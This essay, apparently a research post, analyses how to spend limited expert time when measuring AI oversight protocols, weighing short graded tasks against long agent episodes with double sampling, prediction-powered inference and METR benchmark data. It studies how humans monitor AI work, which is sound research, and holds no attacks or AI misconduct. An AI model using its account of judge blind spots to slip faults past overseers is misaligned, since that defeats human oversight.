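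On these figures, short tasks look far better, but only for failures that can occur in a short task. Six hundred of them would almost always reveal such a failure if it had a 1% rate. A 20-minute task can't show whether an agent will abandon a 42-hour plan after five hours. The case for long episodes therefore depends on how many important failures need a long task to occur. We can't find that number by counting the failures seen in long runs, because some could have appeared in much shorter tasks. For example, a short form-filling test could check whether an agent invents a phone number, but the researchers had no particular reason to write that test before they read the log.

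### Discovering failures and comparing protocols

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank AI models. With so few runs, results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents. Oversight experiments can avoid part of this problem by having judges under two protocols assess the same recorded run. A difference between their verdicts then can't come from variation in the agent's performance between runs.

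The choice of episodes still matters a great deal. With 25 episodes, each verdict moves a protocol's accuracy by 4 percentage points. If judges get 17 episodes right with a critic and 15 without, the critic appears to add 8 points, but that is a net difference of only two episodes, and another set of 25 might reverse it. Adding judges would make the verdict on each episode steadier without making the episodes more representative.

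Variation between runs does much less harm when the aim is to discover failures. If a judge accepts a false conclusion in one run, that is still a failure whatever happens in the next. Varied runs may even help, because they expose the protocol to a wider range of mistakes.

Open-world evaluations are also hard to reproduce, because agents behave differently each time and the websites they use change. This is only a modest problem when an evaluation finds a failure, since researchers can publish the log, as Kapoor and colleagues did for the app, and others can check it for the failure without making the agent repeat it. It is a bigger problem when two teams test different protocols on nominally similar tasks, because there may be no meaningful way to compare their results.

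Reading logs is unreliable too. Logs of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that they may have missed notable behaviour in the app's log. Readers who miss behaviour will find fewer failures, though the ones they find still count. If they notice only half of the failures, the chance of finding one with a 5% rate in 25 episodes drops from 72% to 47%, and the upper bound on the failure rate after finding none doubles to about 23%.

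When an expert misses a fault, a comparison of protocols can favour the wrong one, because judges are scored against the expert's verdict. Suppose a critic leads the judge to a real fault on page 600 of a log, and the expert has missed it. The judge's correct rejection then counts as an error, while a judge who had no critic and noticed nothing gets credit for accepting the work. With only 25 episodes, two or three mistakes like this could hide a real benefit.

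Readers can also see failures that aren't there, or explain real ones badly. Kirgis and colleagues warn that they may have more readily noticed failures they expected, and some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had just stuck to an early conclusion. Readers can check in the log that the agent stopped exploring after five hours without settling that disagreement. But a team that wants to improve an oversight protocol needs to know why the judge missed a fault, and a handful of episodes will often fit several explanations.

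## The case for combining short and long grading

A team can also divide its 200 expert hours between the two kinds of grading. It could screen protocols on short tasks and test the best ones on long episodes. Or it could use only long episodes, checking all of them quickly and grading some in full. People who train AI models face a similar choice between many cheap labels and a few good ones, but they use the labels to teach a model rather than to measure a protocol.

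### Screening on short tasks, then confirming on long episodes

Suppose the team has ten protocols to compare. It could spend 100 hours grading 300 short tasks and run all ten protocols on them. It could then test the best two on 12 long episodes, which would take another 96 hours.

This mainly saves judges' time. It saves less expert time because all ten protocols could share the same 12 graded episodes. If a judge needs two hours for each long episode, judging all 12 takes 240 hours for ten protocols and 48 hours for two.

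Screening also reduces the role of luck. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time under every one of the ten protocols. If the protocols' errors were independent, the one that scored best on 12 episodes would look about 19 points better than it is. With only two protocols left, it would look about 7 points better.

The long episodes can show that a protocol that did well on short tasks fails on realistic work. But the team never tries the rejected protocols on them, so it can't find out whether one of those would have done better. For example, a protocol might give the judge a map of an agent's run, showing which later results depend on which earlier steps. A 50-line program has no such history, so the map adds nothing on short tasks and the team drops it. On long episodes the map might have added 12 points, while the critic that won the screening adds 3. The team would correctly report that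 the critic helps a little, without learning that it had discarded a better protocol.

Screening on short tasks is most likely to wrongly reject protocols designed for problems that only long work has, such as finding a fault in a huge record. The team can reduce this risk by testing one such protocol on the long episodes whatever its screening result, along with another drawn at random from the rejects. Both additions take judging time but no expert time. If the random reject does as well as the protocols that passed, the team has reason to doubt the screening, although 12 episodes would reveal only a large discrepancy.

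### Double sampling

In double sampling, every item is a long episode and only the check is short. Fujii and van der Weide (2016), in *Is Predicted Data a Viable Alternative to Real Data?*, trace the literature on it to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1938. They study its use in poverty surveys, where interviewers ask every household a few cheap questions, such as its size or possessions, and record full spending for only some.

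An oversight experiment could work the same way. A judge gives a verdict on each of 96 long episodes, and an expert spends 20 minutes on each to reach a provisional verdict. The team then picks 21 episodes at random, and an expert spends eight hours grading each one in full. The short checks take 32 hours and the full grades take 168, which uses up the budget of 200 hours.

Each of the 21 episodes now has two scores for the judge, one against the provisional verdict and one against the full verdict. The estimate of the judge's accuracy is

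full score on the 21 + k × (quick score on all 96 − quick score on the 21),

where k is the slope of the line that relates full scores to quick ones. Say the judge agrees with the provisional verdict on 72 of the 96 episodes (75%), but on 17 of the 21 (81%). The 21 were probably a little easier than the rest. If the judge agrees with the full verdict on 15 of the 21 (71%) and k is 0.7, the estimate is 71 + 0.7 × (75 − 81), or about 67%.

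Even if the quick check is too lenient or too harsh, it won't distort this result, because the full grades set the level and the quick scores only adjust for an unrepresentative draw. The draw has to be random, because if experts picked the episodes that looked suspicious, the 21 would no longer represent the rest. It would also be better for a different expert to do the full grading, since someone who has already given a provisional verdict may be inclined to stick to it.

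The 96 episodes also give the team more chances to find failures. A fault that occurs in 1% of runs has a 62% chance of appearing at least once in 96 episodes, compared with 22% in 25. This helps only if an expert can spot the fault in 20 minutes.

### When the quick check is worth its cost

The quick checks use up time that could have paid for four more full grades, so they have to be informative enough to make up for that. Let a be the cost of a quick check and b the cost of a full grade. The team checks m episodes, grades n of them in full, and has a total budget of C = am + bn. Let r be the correlation between quick and full scores, and σ² the variance of the full scores from one episode to the next. In large samples, the variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately

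σ² × [r²/m + (1 − r²)/n].

The quick scores can predict a share r² of the variation in the full scores. That share averages out over all m episodes, while the remaining 1 − r² averages out over only the n fully graded ones.

The best split of the budget makes m/n equal to r/√(1 − r²) × √(b/a), and brings the variance down to σ²(r√a + √(1 − r²)√b)²/C. If the team spends everything on full grades, it can afford C/b of them, with a variance of σ²b/C. Dividing the first variance by the second gives

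(r√(a/b) + √(1 − r²))².

Double sampling is better when this is below 1, which means √(1 − r²) < 1 − r√(a/b). Squaring both sides and rearranging gives r² > 4ab/(a + b)². This condition comes from Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques* (1977). *Some Practical Aspects in Multi-Phase Sampling* (Diana, Preo and Tommasi, 2005) extends it to designs with more than two levels of measurement.

An eight-hour full grade takes 24 times as long as a 20-minute check, so the squared correlation has to exceed 4 × 24/25², or 0.154, and the correlation itself about 0.39. The table shows what 200 hours would achieve at higher correlations, using whole numbers of episodes close to the best split.

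| Correlation | Episodes checked quickly | Of these, graded in full | Variance, relative to full grading alone | Equivalent number of full grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quick check | 0 | 25 | 100% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 22 | 94% | 27 |
| 0.7 | 96 | 21 | 73% | 34 |
| 0.9 | 168 | 18 | 38% | 65 |

The gain is hardly worth the effort at 0.5, but at 0.9 the team gets the precision of 65 full grades in the expert time needed for 25. The standard error falls only to 62% of its original value, because it is the square root of the variance.

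Each of these correlations requires the quick check to be right a certain share of the time. When the team compares two protocols on the same episodes, it needs the correlation for the difference between them. If verdicts are yes or no, a wrong provisional verdict turns one judge's advantage on that episode into a disadvantage of the same size. If the protocol effect is small and the check's errors are unrelated to the judges' errors, the correlation is roughly 1 − 2e, where e is the check's error rate. The 20-minute verdict must therefore match the full one on about 70% of episodes to be of any use, on 85% to reach a correlation of 0.7, and on 95% to reach 0.9. The team would have to measure whether quick checks of long agent runs are that reliable. Even 85% looks demanding, given how often the professionals in GDPval disagreed with no such time limit.

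Experience with poverty surveys is discouraging. Fujii and van der Weide calculated that, across a range of realistic costs, the savings rarely exceeded 25% and were often below 10%. Cheap questions tended to predict poverty poorly, and where they predicted it well, completing the full survey cost little extra. Interviewers also had to travel to each place whichever questions they asked. Fujii and van der Weide advise measuring the real outcome whenever a survey needs new data.

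The cost ratio is more favourable in the oversight example than in the main interview scenarios. A 20-minute check costs about 4% as much as an eight-hour grade, while a short interview cost between 6% and 66% as much as a full one. But oversight experiments also have something like a travel cost, because every extra episode needs an agent run and the time of several judges. If that costs as much as one expert hour per episode and comes out of the same budget, the reduction in variance at a correlation of 0.7 shrinks from 27% to 11%. At two expert hours, it shrinks to 5%. A $1,000 run, like the one for the iPhone app, costs as much as five hours of an expert paid $200 an hour, and a correlation of 0.7 is then no longer enough to make double sampling worthwhile. Double sampling therefore suits a team that already has many recorded runs and judges' verdicts, and is short only of experts.

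### Why stand-alone short tasks can't take the place of the quick check

The correction relies on having both a 20-minute and an eight-hour score for the same episodes. Replacing the 96 quick checks with 96 ordinary short tasks would avoid long agent runs, but the correction would fail. A stand-alone task has no eight-hour score to compare with its 20-minute one, so even 600 of them would not reveal a length gap.

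The two sets of data don't always have to overlap. Researchers can learn the relation between quick and full scores from one sample and apply it to another, which statisticians call non-nested double sampling. For example, a team could reuse last year's full grades and do only quick checks on this year's runs. Fujii and van der Weide expect larger savings from this design, but it assumes that the relation has stayed the same, which is doubtful if this year's agents make mistakes that are harder to see in 20 minutes. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) also requires both samples to represent the same target population, and exam-style questions and week-long agent runs do not.

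Pieces cut from an episode are more useful here. An expert could spend the 20 minutes checking one randomly chosen claim from each agent's report. The result could serve as the quick score because the team can also grade some of the same reports in full and measure how well the two scores correlate. A single claim may well predict the verdict on the whole report poorly, but the team would see that in the correlation and could stop using the check.

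### Prediction-powered inference

A machine-learning model can also supply the quick scores. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a model's predictions for a large set of items with trusted measurements of a small set. The method averages the predictions, then corrects that average using the mean prediction error estimated from the small set. If both sets come from the same distribution, the confidence intervals are valid however poor the model is, and a better model makes them narrower.

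*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that PPI's formula for estimating an average is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. A later version of PPI, which gives less weight to the predictions when they are poor, matches the regression formula used to derive the condition above. Much of what survey statisticians have learned about dividing a budget therefore applies to PPI.

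Researchers already use the method to save human annotation when they evaluate AI systems, as in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026). In an oversight experiment, an AI grader would grade all the episodes and experts would grade a random subset. The AI grader uses no expert time, so if its other costs are negligible, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − r² of what the expert grades alone would give, where r is the correlation between the AI and expert grades. That is 51% when r is 0.7 and 19% when r is 0.9.

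Mozer warns, however, against applying one correction, calculated from all the graded items together, to both arms of an experiment that compares protocols. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time with a critic and 70% without. The AI grader misses some deep faults that the critic finds, so it counts some of the critic-assisted judges' correct rejections as errors and puts their accuracy at 72%. It scores the unaided judges correctly, at 70%. With equal numbers of graded items in each arm, the shared correction is the average of 8 and 0, or 4 points. Adding it to both figures gives 76% and 74%, so the critic appears to help by 2 points instead of 10. The team can remove this error by correcting each protocol separately, using the same fully graded episodes for both. Collecting more expert grades while still sharing one correction would not remove it.

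The problem is likely in oversight research, where protocols are supposed to uncover faults that a superficial reading misses. An AI grader related to the critic could distort the results in the other direction, by making the same mistakes as the critic and counting them as correct. The same advice applies to quick checks by people.

The number of full grades matters too, because the later version uses the fully graded items to estimate how much weight to give the predictions, and that estimate is unreliable when there are few items. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the method can then do worse than ignoring the predictions. For normally distributed data and n full grades, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(n − 2), even if the predictions take no expert time. With 21 full grades this threshold is 0.23, less than the 0.39 needed to justify the time spent on a 20-minute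 check. With only six, the most that 200 hours allows at 30 hours each, it is 0.5. The paper also finds that using the same items to set the weight and calculate the result tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. Splitting the items in half avoids this but raises the required correlation further.

A team can do better than a purely random draw if it knows where the cheap scores are likely to be wrong. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best way to divide a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. Under its rule, the chance that an item goes to the expensive rater rises with the expected size of the cheap rater's error, and the most uncertain items always go there. To keep the estimate unbiased, the rule divides each correction by that chance, so if an episode had a one-in-four chance of a full grade, its correction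 is multiplied by four. The rule saves most when some items are much harder for the cheap rater than others, as may well be the case for agent runs, which differ widely in their depth of dependence. But the team needs a rough estimate of the cheap rater's reliability on each kind of item before it has many full grades, and a poor estimate reduces the benefit.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones for training

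Anyone training a model to judge AI work must also decide how much expert time to spend on each verdict. A model can learn the right pattern from labels that contain many errors, particularly if its earlier training covered the subject, whereas an average calculated from wrong verdicts is itself wrong unless somebody corrects it. Quick labels can therefore be worth collecting for training even when nobody corrects them.

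In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this trade-off on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, such as science questions. Their weak labels came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and their good labels came from the tasks' answer keys. They assigned notional prices of $1 to each good label and 10 cents to each weak one. They then trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the weak labels and then on the good ones.

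The best use of the money depended on the budget. Up to $64, buying only weak labels was best, because the model could not learn the task from the few good labels that the budget allowed. Between about $256 and $512, a mixture worked best. From about $1,000 upwards, good labels alone were best or close to it. In a comparison over three of the tasks, the best mixture for a $257 budget had nine weak labels for every good one, which split the money about equally between the two kinds. The model trained on that mixture was right 77% of the time, compared with 87% when $4,097 was spent on good labels alone.

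Choosing which examples got good labels may also have helped at the lower end of the mixed range. When Mallen and Belrose bought good labels for the examples the partly trained model was least certain about, accuracy at $257 rose from 77% to 79%. Repeated runs varied by about that much, so the gain is only suggestive.

Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, while 256 brought out most of the knowledge in Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels, the smallest number OpenAI's training service accepted, although that service may have had other advantages. These models are now old, and if the trend has continued, the budget at which weak labels stop being worthwhile is lower for current models, which favours fewer and better labels.

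The study provides no direct evidence about length, because the weak and the good labels were for the same short questions. It also did not test whether weak labels help a model become more than 99% reliable, which supervision might require. A small model's mistakes may differ from those of an expert in a hurry, and Mallen and Belrose say it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble work that challenges human experts.

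A commenter in a 2024 forum discussion applied similar reasoning to long work, suggesting that after a great deal of training on short contexts, a model might need only about 1,000 labelled long samples to do well on long ones too. A budget of $2 million would then allow $2,000 per sample, enough for about ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. Or 100 skilled employees, each spending five days per sample, could finish in 50 days. The commenter thought the figure of 1,000 was plausible but had no experiment to support it, and doubted that anyone had yet started labelling with so much effort.

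The commenter also suggested adding hundreds of thousands of weak labels. One part of the model would learn to predict the weak label, and another would learn to predict the difference between the weak and strong labels. This resembles double sampling, except that the model learns a correction for each item, while double sampling needs only the average correction. Individual corrections are harder to learn, which may be one reason to want 1,000 good labels when 21 could be enough for a measurement.

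At ten hours each, 1,000 samples take 10,000 expert hours, fifty times the budget of the team in the example. A company that paid for them could set aside 100 at random before training and use them to compare oversight protocols. It would then have four times as many graded long episodes as that team could grade. The verdicts would have to be reliable, though. The commenter expected people who spent this long on a label to get help from another AI. If they did, the company would first have to find out whether engineers with such help reach the right verdict.

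## How much precision an expert hour buys

With 200 expert hours, a team can grade 25 long episodes or 600 short tasks. The short tasks give a much steadier estimate, but only of how well judges do on short tasks. Long episodes are the better choice if judges' performance differs enough between the two, and simple arithmetic shows how large that difference must be.

### From a budget to a standard error

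If an item costs c expert hours, a budget of B hours pays for n = B/c of them. When the items are independent of one another, the standard error of the judges' average score is

σ/√n = σ√(c/B),

where σ is the standard deviation of the score from one item to the next. A judge scores 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If judges are right with probability p, then σ = √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at an accuracy of 50%, 0.46 at 70% and 0.3 at 90%.

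With σ at 0.5, its highest possible value, 25 long episodes give a standard error of 0.5/√25 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The 600 short tasks give 0.5/√600 = 0.02, or 2 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the team would know the judges' accuracy to within 20 points on long episodes and 4 points on short tasks. The team would need 4,800 expert hours of long episodes to match the precision of the 600 short tasks.

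Similar figures apply to a protocol effect if judges under both protocols assess the same items. If exactly one of the two protocols leads to the right verdict on a quarter of the items, the difference in score is 1 or −1 on those items and 0 on the rest. For a small protocol effect, the standard deviation of this difference is again about 0.5. Splitting the 25 episodes equally between the protocols would double the standard error of the difference to 20 points. A METR researcher made a similar point about AI agents in the discussion under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an April 2026 critique of the organisation's wide confidence intervals. The researcher said that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for all the models, so differences between models are generally significant even when their intervals overlap.

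Adding judges to each episode has a limited effect on precision. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If judges' verdicts followed the same pattern, with even odds on the mixed third, an unlimited number of judges would reduce the standard error for 25 episodes only from 10 points to 8, about the same improvement as adding 12 episodes.

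Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. A statistical model that treats repeated attempts as independent predicts that about 60% of the sets of attempts will be unanimous, all successes or all failures, but 83% were. These figures describe agents attempting tasks, and judgments may vary more from one to the next, especially if the judges are people.

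### Pieces of the same episode

The 2-point figure assumes 600 unrelated tasks. If the team cuts its short tasks from long episodes, pieces of the same episode are likely to resemble each other. For example, an agent that writes confusing code makes every piece of its run harder to judge.

Let ρ be the correlation between judges' scores on two pieces of the same episode, and m the number of pieces from each. The sum of m scores has a variance of mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the correlated pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the episode's average:

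(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of pieces by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision.

Suppose the team takes ten pieces from each of 60 episodes and the correlation is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 600 pieces give about as much precision as 214 independent tasks, and the standard error rises from 2.0 points to 3.4. The table shows other ways to draw 600 pieces with the same correlation.

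| Episodes × pieces from each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 × 1 | 1.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| 200 × 3 | 1.4 | 429 | 2.4 |
| 60 × 10 | 2.8 | 214 | 3.4 |
| 25 × 24 | 5.6 | 107 | 4.8 |
| 10 × 60 | 12.8 | 47 | 7.3 |

Grading ever more pieces of the same 60 episodes would never bring the standard error below 2.9 points.

On these figures, taking one piece from each of 600 episodes is best only if experts need no time to understand a run before judging part of it. If understanding a run takes an hour and judging each piece takes 20 minutes, 200 hours cover one piece from each of 150 episodes (a standard error of 4.1 points), three from each of 100 (3.4 points) or ten from each of 46 (3.9 points). In general, the best number of pieces per episode is √[(h/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ], where h is the time needed to understand the run and c is the time per piece.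 Here it is about 3.5.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. If the correlation were 0.05, ten pieces from each of 60 episodes would give a standard error of 2.5 points, and if it were 0.5, the standard error would be 4.8 points. Examiners have measured how well a medical student's mark on one case predicts the mark on another, but nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for judges of AI work.

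METR faces the same problem in its tests of agents. In a March 2026 note, it describes about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks, with up to 20 in a family. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The formula above gives the same result for 16 tasks when the correlation is exactly 0.2, but METR chose the weighting as a rule of thumb and did not derive it from a measured correlation. To calculate confidence intervals, it repeatedly redraws whole families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task. A team working with pieces of episodes could likewise redraw whole episodes. If it redrew single pieces instead, its intervals would be too narrow.

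### The length gap as a bias

Adding short tasks reduces the standard error but does not change the length gap. Mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, accounts for both because it equals the standard error squared plus the bias squared.

The truth here is the protocol effect on long episodes. Long episodes estimate it without bias if they represent the work that people will have to supervise. Short tasks have a bias equal to the length gap, g. If a long episode costs c_L hours and a short task c_S, short tasks have the smaller mean squared error when

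σ²c_S/B + g² < σ²c_L/B,

which means that the gap, in either direction, is smaller than σ√((c_L − c_S)/B). For the team with 200 hours this is 0.5 × √(7.67/200) = 0.098, or just under 10 points.

| Expert hours | Long episodes | Their standard error, points | Short tasks | Their standard error, points | Break-even length gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 15.8 | 240 | 3.2 | 15.5 |
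| 200 | 25 | 10.0 | 600 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| 800 | 100 | 5.0 | 2,400 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| 2,000 | 250 | 3.2 | 6,000 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 1.4 | 30,000 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

A larger budget favours long episodes. Suppose the true gap is 5 points. With 200 hours, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 5.4 points for short tasks and 10 for long episodes. With 2,000 hours, it is 5.0 for short tasks and 3.2 for long episodes. Ten times the hours barely reduces the error for short tasks, because nearly all of it was already bias at 200 hours.

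This comparison changes little if the short tasks are pieces cut from episodes. With ten pieces from each of 60 episodes, the break-even gap at 200 hours falls from 9.8 points to 9.4.

A reanalysis of METR's data shows how differently random and systematic errors behave. METR summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in those times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the confidence intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

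In the same reanalysis, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, presumably because an error that affects all models alike mostly cancels in comparisons between them. The same could happen with protocols. If two kinds of AI critic both help 5 points less on long episodes than on short tasks, short tasks overstate how much each helps on long episodes but give the right difference between them. The break-even figures then apply to the difference between the two critics' length gaps, which may be much smaller than either gap. Critics of the same design might well have similar length gaps, but a critic and a debate could easily have different ones.

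### Why short tasks alone can't measure the gap

A team could use the break-even figure directly if it knew the length gap, but it can't estimate that gap from short tasks alone because they provide no information about long episodes.

Long episodes do contain it, but 200 hours of them don't provide enough. The break-even gap is almost the same size as the standard error of the long episodes, so even a team that spent all 200 hours on them, and needed no expert time for its short-task results, could not distinguish a 10-point gap from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size at the usual 95% level, the team would need about 196 long episodes, or nearly 1,570 hours. With that many hours, long episodes would be the better choice unless the gap was under about 3.5 points.

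Measuring the protocol effect on tasks of 3, 10 and 30 minutes and extending the trend to eight hours would take less expert time, but METR's data suggest that the extrapolation could be unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI models and compared this with the time a person needs. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily at greater lengths. Someone who had seen only the tasks between 3 and 30 minutes might have concluded that length made no difference, and would have been badly wrong about five-hour tasks. These data cover whether agents succeed rather than whether judges notice their mistakes, but judges' accuracy could also change abruptly with length.

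The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the curve used to extend the trend, which lets results on short tasks change the estimate for long ones. METR's March note tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours. When METR replaced the model's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the model's record had improved. The original curve had to slope gently to fit occasional failures on very easy tasks, so it crossed the 50% line at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed the line sooner.

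In practice the team has to rely on its beliefs about the gap. Large gaps count for more than small ones because the error grows with the square of the gap. If the gap is equally likely to be zero or 15 points, its average is 7.5, which is below the break-even figure. But its root mean square is 10.6, which is above that figure, so long episodes are slightly better.

If the team expects a gap of around 10 points but doesn't know in which direction, using both long episodes and short tasks is better than using either alone. With 20 long episodes and 120 short tasks, which together take 200 hours, a plain average of the two results has a typical error of 7.8 points, compared with 10.0 for long episodes alone and 10.2 for short tasks alone. Unlike double sampling, averaging doesn't correct the short-task result, so whether it helps depends on how good the team's guess about the gap is. If the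 gap were actually 20 points, the average would have a typical error of 11.7 points, which is worse than long episodes alone.

### Partial scores for long episodes

All these figures count a long episode the same as a short task, as one verdict that is either right or wrong. But an expert who has spent eight hours on an agent's run could record whether each of its main claims holds up, as well as whether to accept the run. The team could then score judges on the share of those claims they assess correctly.

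The design effect can be used to estimate how much this might help. If the expert gives verdicts on ten parts of each episode, and judges' scores on the parts have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The standard deviation of an episode's score then falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × √(2.8/10), or 0.26. The standard error for 25 episodes drops from 10 points to 5.3, a level of precision that would take about 89 episodes without partial scores. The break-even gap drops to 4.9 points, so partial scores strongly favor long episodes if experts can produce the scores without taking longer.

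Tests of agents already use such scores. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 AI models on 46 long computing tasks, such as repairing a broken data-processing project. A program checks each subtask, and the final score is a weighted average from 0 to 1. An agent passes with a score of at least 0.95. Of the 782 runs, 6.4% passed, 62.8% earned partial credit and 30.8% scored below 0.05. Pass-or-fail scoring would not distinguish the last two groups.

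Partial scores can vary more than pass-or-fail results. The published distribution implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 for partial scores, slightly more than the 0.24 for pass-or-fail results, which is low only because nearly every run fails. Partial scores can also distinguish models that pass the same number of tasks. GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 each passed one task, but their average partial scores were 0.27 and 0.32. That difference may be due to chance, since an average over 46 tasks with this spread has a standard error of about 0.04.

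Partial scores also measure something different from pass rates. Models' pass rates and average scores had a rank correlation of 0.74, so they sometimes ranked models differently. In 14 runs the agent stopped early with a score of at least 0.75, apparently because it had judged the task complete. Seven models did this on the same legal task, with scores between 0.80 and 0.87. A judge of AI work could similarly get a high partial score by assessing nine claims correctly but missing the one error that makes the report's conclusion false. If the team cares about whether judges accept bad work, it also has to report how often they do, with the larger standard error of that measure.

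Two features of Li and colleagues' test limit how far it applies to oversight. Grading is automatic, so the test doesn't show how long an expert would need to assess the parts of an open-ended project. Most failed runs ran out of time, usually after 90 minutes, so the partial scores reflect speed as well as quality.

### When long episodes vary more, or cost less

The break-even gap depends much more on the spread of long-episode scores than on the spread of short-task scores, because the short tasks' standard error is already tiny. The long-episode spread could be larger because a long run gives a protocol more opportunities to help or mislead a judge, so two protocols might lead to different verdicts more often. It could be smaller if nearly every long run contains a serious fault, since judges who reject everything will then nearly always be right under either protocol.

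That second situation would produce a small standard error but not a useful experiment. At the pass rate in Li and colleagues' test, 25 runs would include only one or two good ones. The team would have to select episodes to include enough good and bad work, then adjust the result if real work has a different balance.

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the 200 hours and the short tasks as before.

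| Long episodes | Standard error, points | Break-even length gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| Original example: protocols differ on a quarter of episodes, 8 hours each | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Protocols differ on a tenth of episodes | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Protocols differ on half of episodes | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| Scores from ten parts of each episode | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 hours each (100 episodes) | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 30 hours each (6 episodes) | 20.4 | 20.3 |

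Under these assumptions, the break-even gap ranges from under 5 points to 20. Two teams could therefore agree about the length gap and still be right to choose differently if one supervises two-hour office tasks and the other supervises month-long research projects.

### What long tasks cost to make

The formulas also assume that a team can get as many long tasks as its experts have time to grade. METR's experience suggests otherwise. Although its experts mostly carry out tasks to time them rather than grade agents' runs, an oversight experiment also needs tasks for its agents, and a shortage of them has the same effect on its standard error.

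METR's March note says that none of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and that the confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the analysis. When it left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the change came from five research-engineering tasks on which the model had done very well.

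The shortage is worst among long tasks, where it matters most. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which made its intervals noticeably narrower. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) still gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. According to the April critique, the 82 tasks under four minutes add almost nothing because the model succeeds at 98% of them, and it questions why METR doesn't simply pay for more long ones.

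One commenter asked Thomas Kwa of METR how hard it is to design new tasks. Kwa replied that researchers had already spent several person-years on an incomplete set of human timings. He expected making and timing tasks to become exponentially harder as the tasks get longer, while their validity declines, because most work that takes a person 16 hours or more isn't self-contained. At some point the effort would no longer be worthwhile. A METR researcher added that money was not the only obstacle. METR had built a set of long programming tasks with Epoch AI, but they were too different from its existing tasks, and models could already do some of them before the set was finished.

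In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, recorded in September 2025, METR's David Rein estimated that the human timings for its main collection had cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Creating the tasks cost more. METR has fewer timings for long tasks because they require people with rarer skills, who charge more and fail more often. If preparing a task takes 8 expert hours on top of the 8 for grading, the team with 200 hours can run 12 long episodes instead of 25, and its standard error rises to 14 points. It can recover some of the lost precision by running several agents on each task, but runs of the same task are likely to be correlated, just like pieces of the same episode.

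METR has since changed its practice. From May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, with estimates of how long people would need. In one of them, AI models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored the results. METR is therefore spending more expert time judging individual pieces of work and accepting rougher estimates of how long the tasks take people. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends to remain hard to establish on tasks without a checkable answer.

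METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published ten days later, went further and used a single task. Each participant spent eight hours trying to make the same model-training program run faster, with help from one of two AI models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Giving everyone the same task keeps differences between tasks out of the comparison, which makes a small study more precise. But adding participants would only make the 1.8 figure more precise for that one program. To find out whether it holds for other research work, METR would have to add more tasks.

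## What medical examinations found about long and short cases

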